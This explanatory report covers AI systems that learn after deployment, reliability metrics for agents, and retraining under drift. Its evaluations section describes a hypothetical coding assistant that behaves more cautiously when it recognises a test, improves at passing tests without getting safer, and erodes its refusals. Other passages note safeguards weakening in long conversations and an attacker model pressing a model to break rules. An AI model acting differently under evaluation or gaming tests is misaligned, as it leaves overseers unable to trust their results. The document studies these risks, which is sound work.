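# Predictability and Learning from Mistakes in Deployed AI Systems

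## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to learn?

A deployed AI system is one that people use for real work, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a program that sorts insurance claims. The developer is the company that trained it. The operator is the person or organisation that runs it in their own work and answers for the results. Operators generally want a system to keep behaving as it did when they tried it out. They also want it to stop making mistakes that someone has already pointed out, which requires changing its behaviour. Researchers call this kind of change after release continual learning. It is useful, but awkward because it happens after testing is over, while people are using the system.

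In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, University of Oxford researcher Fazl Barez describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that makes the same mistake on a team's code even after the team has corrected it a hundred times. Suppose the team stores every time in UTC, the international standard, but CodeBot keeps writing code that uses the local clock. A programmer points this out on Monday and CodeBot fixes the line, but on Tuesday it uses local time again. For the error to stop, Monday's correction has to change something in CodeBot that is still changed on Tuesday. This could be the text CodeBot is working from, a set of notes it can consult, or the numbers inside the model.

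### The frozen release cycle

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer from Transformer, describes how the weights start out random and training adjusts them bit by bit until the network's outputs are useful. Later stages of training often use a reward signal, a score that training tries to raise. The score might come from people's ratings of the answers, or from whether a piece of code passes its tests. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights that a developer can test, release or go back to.

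A developer usually trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates the frozen checkpoint and then releases it. Conversations after release don't change the weights, even when a user tells the model it did a good job. The developer may use such feedback to train the next version, but also freezes and evaluates that version before releasing it.

Test results apply to the released product because the model's weights are frozen. When a government safety institute tests a model for dangerous capabilities, it tests the same weights that users will later reach through the app. The answers still vary, because a language model picks its words partly at random, but the odds of each answer to a given input stay the same. Freezing the weights also keeps users from damaging the model. *Transformer* notes that if every user reaction altered the weights, malicious users could easily teach a model to be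 racist, and well-meaning ones would probably erase some of its original training.

Barez concedes that companies disclose little about how often they replace the model behind a product, so users cannot be sure they are using the same model as yesterday.

### Three places to keep a lesson

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts learning after release into three levels, based on where the system keeps what it learned: in the current session, in an external store, or in its parameters (for a language model, mainly its weights).

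Learning within a session needs only the model and its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Once the programmer has typed "we use UTC here", that sentence is part of the text, and CodeBot's later answers in the same conversation will probably follow it. These windows are large. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold roughly two million tokens (words or pieces of words), which Transformer puts at about 25 novels. But the lesson disappears when the session ends, and it affects only the person who gave it. That person can read the whole transcript and can undo the lesson by opening a new chat. However, the transcript does not fully show how it has affected the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that current models' accuracy can already fall as a conversation gets longer, and that their safeguards can weaken enough for an attacker to get an answer the model would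 have refused at the start.

CodeBot can carry a lesson into a later session by writing a note, such as "this team stores times in UTC", to a persistent store like a file or database and reading it back. The model's weights don't change. The note lasts until someone edits or deletes it, even if it is wrong or out of date. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI as saying that an earlier version of ChatGPT's memory could hold both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle".

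How many people a stored lesson reaches depends on who shares the store. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, describes stores that several agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) can use at once. A company might give all its agents read-only access to one store and let them both read and write to a separate store for each user. The memories are ordinary files, and a log records which agent and session each one came from. The developer building on the service can restore an earlier version or redact part of the history. Consumer products offer less visibility and control. According to OpenAI's help page, the summary that ChatGPT shows its users does not necessarily include everything its memory can draw on. Choosing "Don't mention this again" does not delete the original source, and past chats remain even after a user deletes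 the remembered information.

The deepest way for a deployed system to learn is through changes to its weights. Users accept, reject or correct CodeBot's suggestions, software turns those reactions into a reward signal, and training uses that signal to adjust the weights. Users then no longer need to remind CodeBot to use UTC, because training has made code that uses UTC more probable. If the developer updates one model for everybody, a habit learned from one team affects every customer, including those who want local time. Training a separate copy for each customer avoids that problem, but the developer then has to store and test many different models.

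When a system learns by changing its weights, the lesson is hard to inspect because it isn't stored as readable text. Barez writes that if a stored document causes harm, someone can delete it, but if the harmful pattern is in the weights, someone has to alter them precisely, and "we don't know how to do this reliably". Restoring an earlier checkpoint does work, but it also removes every good lesson learned since. New training can also overwrite old abilities, including the training that made a model refuse harmful requests, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. One partial remedy is low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional layers that an operator can later remove. Transformer reports that the method suits small updates but cannot handle larger changes of skill.

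Pacchiardi and colleagues use one notation for all three levels. Let *x* be the input and *z* the system's internal state, meaning everything inside the system that can influence the answer: earlier messages, stored memories, and weights. The system draws its output from p(· | *z*, *x*), the probability distribution over possible outputs given that state and input. After each turn, an update rule produces a new *z* from the old one, the input, the output, and any feedback. In the programmer's case, the correction adds information about UTC to *z*, which changes the probability that the same request *x* produces local time. In a frozen system, *z* keeps its release value, so the probabilities depend only on *x*.

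This use of "frozen" is stricter than the everyday one. A model with frozen weights can be part of a system that is not frozen, such as ChatGPT with memory switched on. Such a system is adaptive, meaning that its later behaviour depends on its experience in deployment, wherever it stores that experience.

### When releases come faster

New versions of a system also change its behaviour, and they often include lessons from users. But Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions and any extra training a customer orders from continual learning, because neither is a continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience. People decide to train the system and later decide to release it, so there is a fixed checkpoint to test in between.

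The distinction between releasing a series of frozen models and learning continuously is easy to apply when a release comes every few months. It is harder to apply to Cursor, a maker of coding tools that trains on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) reports that Cursor can ship a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Each checkpoint goes through automated tests first, so formally this is a series of frozen models, but a programmer may use several of them in one working day. Such short intervals also limit testing. An automated suite can run in an afternoon, but if outside experts needed three weeks to examine a checkpoint, it would be replaced long before their report was ready. If the interval shrank to a single conversation, there would be little practical difference between rapid release and continuous learning.

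### Why evaluations expire

Barez's argument starts from the fact that, in the frozen cycle, the tested model and the released model are the same. A safety institute tests a model M and writes a report about it, and the report is useful because the public also gets M. If M keeps learning after release by updating its weights, the public gets M on the first day and then a series of altered models that nobody has examined. The report is still accurate about M, but M now exists only as a saved checkpoint, if at all.

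Barez then imagines how CodeBot could change over six months of ordinary use, without any attacker. CodeBot passed its tests, in which it refused to write malware and had only limited ability to help exploit known vulnerabilities. Since then it has worked with security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons, and it has become better at exploiting them, which no one intended. Other users have objected to its refusals, saying that they are security professionals, and many of them were telling the truth. Giving way after an objection usually raises user satisfaction, so a system that updates on satisfaction refuses less over thousands of conversations. CodeBot might also learn to recognize the formal, systematic style of an evaluation and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere, in which case even a new test would give misleading results.

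Evaluators can keep testing a system as it learns. Barez objects that a system which learns from everything will also learn from its tests, and may get better at passing them without getting safer. Evaluators can prevent this by switching learning off during the tests, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose in their own design for test environments. The amount of testing required is a harder problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard a full evaluation after every update as ideal, but infeasible when updates are frequent and differ from user to user, because each user's system then has to be tested separately.

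CodeBot is hypothetical, and Barez does not measure how quickly a real evaluation loses its value. The best support comes from ordinary one-off training, where Pacchiardi and colleagues collect cases in which changing one trait also changed another. Rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational personality made one model more likely to mention goblins. Training models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour has made them misbehave more broadly. These cases show that the mechanism is real, but not how fast it operates in a system that learns a little at a time. An evaluation of a system that has changed slightly may still be mostly right, and Barez's term "half-life" allows for gradual decay. Operators would have to measure how long a given result stays valid for each system.

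Barez limits the argument to weights and treats memory as lookup. This arguably understates how much memory can change a system's behavior. A test on an account with an empty memory only shows how the system behaves before it has stored anything. A stored note that the user is a security professional could change what the system refuses in every later session, even though the weights stay the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider such failures plausible for stored memories as well. The practical difference is how they can be repaired, since someone who finds the note can delete it.

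### What is in use in late 2026

Learning within a session is standard in chatbots and agents, and during 2026 the large developers put much of their effort into memory that persists between sessions. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of facts, which it saved mostly when users told it to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that picks out memories from past chats without being asked. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, introduced a rebuilt version of that process, first for paying users in the United States and then, over the following weeks, for other countries and for users of the free service. OpenAI says it had cut the computing power needed to serve free users by a factor of about five, and it speaks of applying memory to hundreds of millions of users. Many people therefore use an adaptive system without trying to teach it anything.

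Anthropic uses the word "dreaming" for a similar process aimed at businesses. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled job that reviews agents' past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and other patterns, and reorganises the stored memories. The customer can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first. This is close to what CodeBot's team wanted. Dreaming was released in May as a research preview, available on request. The simpler memory feature was already in public beta, and Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, credits it with 97% fewer first-pass errors. That figure comes from a customer endorsement in Anthropic's own announcement, which doesn't give the number of tasks or describe the comparison.

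Routinely updating the weights of large general-purpose models is at an earlier stage, at least judging by what was public up to the summer. In January Barez wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models, and in the spring Pacchiardi and colleagues still described changing a model's weights after release as a research topic. Google's experimental Titans design, for instance, keeps the main model frozen while a small memory module beside it updates its own weights as surprising information arrives. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese technology report from late August, repeated an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning.

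*Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a mid-2026 article in the Gradient Flow newsletter, counts more than 20 startups whose core business involves some form of learning from use. Gradient Flow expects stored memories and revised instructions to spread first, since they are comparatively cheap and a person can inspect and reverse them. It guesses that weight updates will take hold first in high-volume work with clear feedback, once teams have convincing answers on privacy, deliberately corrupted feedback and how to reverse bad updates.

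## What do operators want when they ask for predictable behaviour, and can it be measured?

Consider an airline that uses an AI agent to answer refund requests. If its managers say the agent must be predictable, they could mean any of five things:

- The agent makes the same decision when the same request arrives twice.
- It still makes that decision after the developer updates the model.
- It makes the same decision when a customer words the request differently.
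- The managers know in advance which requests it will get wrong.
- Its mistakes have a limit, so that it might refuse a valid refund but could never pay out a hundred times the fare.

An agent can meet some of these demands and still be useless. For example, one that refuses every refund gives the same answer to the same request, however customers word it, and never overpays.

### Twelve metrics for reliability

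Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure most of these demands in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They drew on aviation, nuclear power and car safety, where engineers have long considered more than average performance. They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

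| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all pass or all fail |
| | Choice of actions | How similar the mix of actions is across runs |
| | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is across runs |
| | Resources | How little the cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
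| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool names change, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
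| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations |

"Predictability" in this scheme covers only the agent's own confidence, which is much narrower than what the airline's managers want. None of the twelve metrics compares a system before and after an update.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, with GPT-5.2 counted twice, at different settings. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

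Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers then tried five rewordings of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data the agents received. They asked the agents to rate their own confidence after finishing, and had a language model check the transcripts for broken rules.

### What the Princeton group found

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists agents with accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability scores from only 0.69 to 0.87.

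Part of that contrast arises because the overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and all 15 agents already score between 0.84 and 0.99 on robustness, leaving that score little room to rise. The four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. The individual metrics are therefore more informative than the average.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. When a well-calibrated agent reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. But an agent could report 80% for every task, succeed on 80% of them, and still not help its operator choose which answers to check. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where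 some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the dashboard scores 0.54.

Rewording instructions caused more trouble than technical faults. Most agents still worked well when a tool timed out or a field had a new name, but some did much worse when "cancel my subscription" became "end my plan". Scores for prompt robustness range from 0.76 to 0.96. An agent that scores 0.76 succeeds about a quarter less often when its instructions are reworded.

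Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1% would score 0.99 on their safety formula. A small test can also miss rare disasters. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 conversations, and a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations has about a 12% chance of appearing in them.

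The study does not cover the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), by researchers at Google, does cover them, but with a narrower test. The test has 136 groups of four similar questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its main score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right and scored 92.4% on this stricter measure, while Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% of single answers right and scored 63.0%. These figures probably overstate everyday failure rates, because the test includes only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

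### Consistency is not quality

Outcome consistency is calculated from *p*, the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score for that task, 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

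A task the agent solves 90% of the time scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. If the runs are independent, the agent solves it five times in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A task it solves half the time scores 0, and a task it always solves or always fails scores 1.

The least accurate agent on Princeton's dashboard solved only 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other 14 agents. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini got nearly the same result on every run of one task with several kinds of fault. Everything they returned was correct, but they missed about 30% of what they should have found.

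This matters for one of the Princeton group's more surprising results, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. But small models also fail more often, and the formula counts a task failed every time as fully consistent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long chains of software calls, counts only successes and finds the opposite pattern. When all five runs had to succeed instead of one, two small models' scores fell by 14.6 and 26.3 percentage points, while the leading models' scores fell by between 1.8 and 3.8. The two studies used different tasks and models, so neither refutes the other. An operator who needs working results should still check how often every run succeeds. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet passed 24 tasks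 at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time.

Five runs also give only a rough estimate. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but over five runs it will sometimes pass or fail every time by luck, and its expected score is 0.2. An earlier version of the formula, in the group's preprint, gave 0 to any task with mixed results, however small the variation, and four readers independently pointed out the mistake.

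### Why a frozen model gives different answers

A frozen model's answers vary partly because it picks words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, which should make a model pick its most probable next word every time, but the results still varied.

They attribute the remaining variation to rounding and to the way servers share work. Computers round numbers when they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two words are almost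 equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that word influences everything it writes afterwards. A customer could therefore get a different refund decision depending on how many other people are using the server.

Removing random variation from a model's computation does not make an agent reliable. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. One built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. The researchers then ran three smaller models at temperature zero, with software whose results do not depend on batch size. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third.

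How consistently a model completes a task also depends on how the screen looks and how clear the instructions are. When two of the three runs had cosmetic changes to the screen, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every time fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. Clearer instructions raised that share from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5. The researchers consulted the grading script when they wrote those instructions, so an ordinary operator might gain less. But specifying exactly what counts as a finished task takes little effort and doesn't require changing the model.

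### Updates and withdrawn versions

A new version can be better on average and still cause problems for an operator. Suppose that, of the 100 kinds of request the airline handles, the old version gets 80 right and the new one gets 85. The new version might have fixed 12 kinds and broken seven that used to work. Engineers call such a loss a regression. The airline's staff had learned to check the 20 kinds that the old version got wrong, so nobody is checking the seven that the new version broke.

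Operators therefore often pin a version, which means setting their software to request one specific release by name instead of the provider's latest. This gives them time to test a new release before they switch. They can run both versions several times on their own tasks and count how many tasks have gone from always solved to sometimes failed, and how many have gone the other way. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use this kind of comparison for changes of settings, and it would work equally well for versions. However, a pinned model keeps its old mistakes as well as its strengths.

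It also works only while the provider keeps the old version running. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash in the summer of 2026 to help select their questions. By the time they ran their evaluation, Google had retired it and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left Gemini 3.5 Flash out. That model was also one of the newest in the Princeton study, so some of those reliability scores already describe a withdrawn model. An operator that had built its checks around it would have to repeat them on a date Google chose, which is a practical reason to object to a withdrawal even when the replacement is better.

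### Knowing where a system works

Operators can tolerate an imperfect system if they can predict when it will fail. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues argue that being able to predict this should take priority over performance. Their example is a delivery robot that sometimes fails, but whose owner can tell in advance which deliveries it will complete correctly and safely. They call those deliveries the robot's valid operating range.

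They also imagine six self-driving cars with the same average score of 62.5%. One car's success depends only on how winding the road is, and another's only on how foggy it is, so their owners can check the route or the weather and decide whether to drive themselves. Two of the other cars show no simple pattern in either fog or bends, so knowing only the road and the weather does little to help their owners decide.

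A system's unpredictability is defined as the lowest expected error that any forecaster of a given kind could achieve when predicting whether the system will succeed. If a system succeeds 70% of the time and the forecaster can't tell which cases will succeed, the best forecast is always 0.7, with an average squared error of 0.21. If the forecaster can tell exactly, the error is 0. As with outcome consistency, a system that is always wrong is perfectly predictable, so Zhou and colleagues measure validity separately.

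The approach works only if someone can see a pattern in the failures beforehand, and the evidence on current models is mixed. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, so an operator could reasonably trust the models more with text. But the pattern mostly disappeared within groups of similar questions. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group, it usually failed on just one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. Human intuition was also a poor guide. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which models almost always get right, and found it easy to count objects, which models often get wrong. Operators therefore have to test a system to find its weak spots, and testing will locate them only roughly.

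### Minimum standards for financial agents

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from September, combines several of these ideas. Its first author, Mike Hsu, used to be the acting head of a US banking regulator. The draft suggests that every agent at a bank should have a document, called a Profile, stating where the bank can rely on the agent. The Profile records how much the agent does on its own, what work it is for, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls surround it.

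Each Profile also sets floors, which are conditions the agent must meet regardless of its average performance. For example, an agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime must never invent facts in a draft report, and a coding agent must attempt no catastrophic action during the tests. If an agent fails a safety floor, the bank cannot issue the Profile. The draft doesn't yet set figures for most of the measurable floors, such as the "mandatory threshold" for how often agents must recognise that a task is outside their remit.

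The Profile limits damage mainly by restricting what the agent can do. The coding agent may propose changes to a program, but a person has to approve them, and the agent has no permission to deploy them. For the airline, a refund cap built into the payment software would be a firmer guarantee than any number of tests in which the agent did not overpay. However, a cap would not stop the agent from making many small mistakes.

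In both of the draft's worked examples, the Profile expires after one month, or sooner if the model, the tools or the controls change materially. In another example, a supplier releases a new model version and the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent. This would be hard to combine with frequent learning. Cursor, the coding company, can release a new checkpoint every five hours, which could trigger several retests a day. The proposal is also untried, so it is not yet known whether two banks would describe the same agent in the same way, or whether the tests would be worth their cost.

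### Would a capable enough model make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers should not rely on greater capability alone to make models reliable, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that a model that never made a mistake would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence every time.

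Some evidence supports the objection. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, more capable models were also more reliable, with a few exceptions. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) found that the five strongest models fell from 92.9% to 46.3% when researchers added hazards to the agents' surroundings. Most of that drop was due to a lack of capability. It came from tasks that the models could no longer solve on any attempt, so making the same models more consistent would not have recovered those tasks.

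Models with similar average scores can differ widely in how consistently they succeed. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, gave coding agents 100 difficult programming tasks, five times each. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks all five times on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. A team that can run several attempts and check them would probably prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while one that needs the first attempt to be right might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

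In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the accuracy at which the pattern of a model's errors would stop mattering at 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that work unsupervised where mistakes are serious. An airline agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would make ten mistakes a day at 99% accuracy and about one every 100 days at 99.999%. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach the accuracy needed, though they admit they could be wrong.

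Even that accuracy would not limit how large the one remaining mistake could be. And a more capable model usually reaches an operator as a new version, so the airline would still have to find out which requests the new version handles differently.

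## What is gained by letting a system learn from its mistakes, and when is the price too high?

An operator can avoid surprises from new versions by never installing them, but the model's accuracy can still fall because the people, products and rules it is used with keep changing.

### How a frozen model goes out of date

A hospital might use a frozen model to predict which patients will return within 30 days of going home. The model learned from records of the hospital's past patients, and those records could become a poor guide for several reasons. The hospital might start treating older people. A bad flu season might raise the share of patients who return. Or a new drug might make a worrying blood result harmless, so that patients with that result have a better outlook than they did last year.

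Let *X* be a patient's data and *Y* whether the patient returns. Older patients change P(*X*), the mix of inputs, and a bad flu season changes P(*Y*), how common each outcome is. The new drug changes P(*Y* | *X*), the chance of each outcome given the data. Researchers call this last change concept drift, and after it the relation the model learned is no longer true. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that predictions often become less reliable without any explicit sign. The hospital has to wait 30 days to learn whether a prediction was right, so even a model that learned from every patient would be a month behind.

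Sometimes the model shouldn't adapt. Suppose the laboratory changes its unit for blood sugar, which divides every reading by about 18 even though the patients are the same as before. A model retrained on the new numbers would learn a fault in the data, and could go wrong again once someone corrected the fault. An alarm based only on the error rate cannot distinguish this fault from a real change in the patients.

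Sadeghian and colleagues compared seven policies for dealing with drift on 13 data streams, eight real and five partly artificial. Each policy earned a point for every correct prediction and lost a fixed number of points for every retraining. If the penalty is 500 points, a retraining has to prevent more than 500 errors to be worthwhile. When the penalty was small, the policies that retrained most did best. When it was larger, a policy that first checked whether accuracy had really dropped beat three simpler policies (retraining at every alarm, retraining on a schedule, and never retraining) on four of the streams, but only within a limited range of penalties. If the penalty is large enough, never retraining must score highest, because it never loses those points.

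The cautious policy also made fewer needless updates. On streams where the researchers knew when the real change came, it retrained too early an eighth to a third as often as the policy that reacted to every alarm. But it scored lower overall on most of the partly artificial streams, so the benefit of avoiding false alarms did not outweigh the drawbacks of caution there.

A language model goes out of date in a similar way. If the makers of a software library rename a function, a frozen CodeBot will keep writing the old name.

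### An agent that learns as it works

Retraining on a schedule can bring a model up to date, but an agent could also learn from each task as it goes. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They gave it instructions containing several complicated rules, and a second model played a user trying to get it to break them. Qwen3-8B followed its instructions 54.3% of the time without this attacker and 27.2% of the time with it. The attacker adapted as the model improved, so the researchers argue that a single round of training beforehand could not have solved the task.

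The model worked through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. After each attempt, a checker scored whether the model had followed the rules, and the attempt and its score went into a store of recent attempts. Meanwhile, a training process drew random samples from that store, used them to adjust a small removable layer added to the model's weights, and loaded the result into the running system. The researchers compared three training methods with leaving the model unchanged and with putting examples from earlier scenarios into its context.

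| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Forgetting (percentage points) | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Examples in context | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

REINFORCE++ and PPO are standard methods that learn from a score alone, while self-distillation also uses feedback in words. Forgetting is the average drop from the model's best result on an earlier group to its final result on that group.

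The final figure of 75.2% slightly overstates what a new user would get, since it includes scenarios the model had trained on. The 61.2% on unseen groups is a better estimate, and it is still more than twice the starting rate. Examples in context did not help, although a larger model might make better use of them. The experiment covers one small model and one task, with a checker that could score every answer immediately, whereas the hospital in the earlier example has no comparable checker.

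Learning also became unstable when the researchers reused each experience too many times. With REINFORCE++, allowing up to 25 updates per experience improved the results, but allowing 50 made performance collapse. In an experiment, such a collapse wastes some computing time, but in a live service it would affect customers unless someone caught it first. Cursor has measured gains from training on real customers' reactions, but those customers also encountered some of the mistakes.

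### Keeping the old lessons

*ESCROW* (2026) measured forgetting in an agent for office work governed by company policies. The researchers took feedback from four successive 15-day periods of real use, with 210 cases in each, and replayed it in order, revising the agent each time. Without a record of the cases the agent had already fixed, the share of old cases it could solve in at least one of several attempts fell from 85.7% to 70%. When the researchers kept those cases and checked each revision against them, the share stayed near 84%. The agent handled new cases about equally well either way, so these checks did not noticeably slow its learning.

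Storing old cases is often impractical in manufacturing because of the volume of data, the rules about it or the limits of the computer system, according to Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*. They propose recovering some of the old data from the network. Training tends to push a network towards a solution that separates its categories by the widest possible margin, and the weights then contain enough information to reconstruct some of the training examples. The network can train on these reconstructions together with the new data.

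Janetzky and colleagues tested the method on several public datasets and on predictive maintenance at Bosch, the German engineering company, using data from a high-volume precision machining process. They report large improvements throughout. The method suits a factory that lacks storage space. It is more awkward for an operator that deleted its records for legal or privacy reasons, because the records are not really gone if a network can reproduce them.

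### Trial and error, or trial without error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, made the case for accepting some mistakes long before these systems existed, in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. The book opens by distinguishing two ways to manage risk, "trial and error, and trial without error," as quoted in Hidden Cove's essay *Carrying the Fire*. Under the second, nobody may try something until they can show that it will do no harm.

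Wildavsky objects that people often can't discover a danger without trying the thing that poses it. Preventing every harm in advance requires a central authority to predict what will go wrong, and the authority will miss some dangers and waste effort on others. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a magazine review of the book, describes the alternative as large numbers of people making small ventures into the unknown. Some get hurt, but everyone else learns from what happened. Wildavsky uses the term "resilience" for the resulting ability to recover and improve.

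He also argued that precautions can make people less safe. Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political thought, summarises two of his examples. If a regulator bans a very slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, manufacturers may replace it with one that nobody knows much about. If a regulator requires everyone to follow the safest known practice, nobody can try another that might be safer.

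The point about required practices supports letting an AI system learn, since a system that isn't allowed to depart from its tested behaviour cannot find anything better. But the chemical example supports keeping a system that doesn't learn, because its faults, like those of the old chemical, are at least familiar.

The number of separate trials matters too. Wildavsky's argument relies on many people trying different things on a small scale, so that a failure hurts only a few people and the rest can learn from it. When a developer updates one CodeBot for every customer, a bad update can affect all of them, and no customer has a different version for comparison.

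According to the publisher's summary of *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm in advance. The difficulty is deciding which harms warrant this.

### When the first error is the last

Another group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Paula Consolini, studied organisations that could not safely learn by failing, such as air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers. These seemed to have far fewer accidents than their dangers would suggest. Organisation theorists generally assumed that groups learn by trial and error. According to a recollection in *Organizing for Reliability*, the possibility of groups in which "the first error was the last trial" led people to look for another explanation. Researchers came to call such groups high-reliability organisations.

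Schulman (2021), a political scientist who studies these organisations, explains why they can't rely on averages. A disaster estimated to happen once in a hundred years could still happen two years in a row, so nuclear plant managers can't plan around that estimate. They instead decide that certain events must never happen, and accept that they will sometimes be too cautious. Operators shut down a reactor when they face conditions that nobody has analysed, even if nothing has gone wrong.

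These organisations still learn a great deal, but from warning signs that come well before an accident. Schulman's examples include a reactor running too hot, the loss of backup equipment, and too much noise in a control room. An AI operator could do something similar. If an airline's refund agent tries to pay a customer $40,000 and the payment software blocks it, the airline can learn from the attempt without losing any money.

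Wildavsky and Schulman drew opposite lessons from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a letter dated 1 April 1979, days after the accident, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, denied that it refuted his view and took it as evidence that risk is part of life. Schulman lists it among the disasters that people could have prevented with information someone already had or should have had. If most disasters are like that, anticipating them is more practical than Wildavsky supposed.

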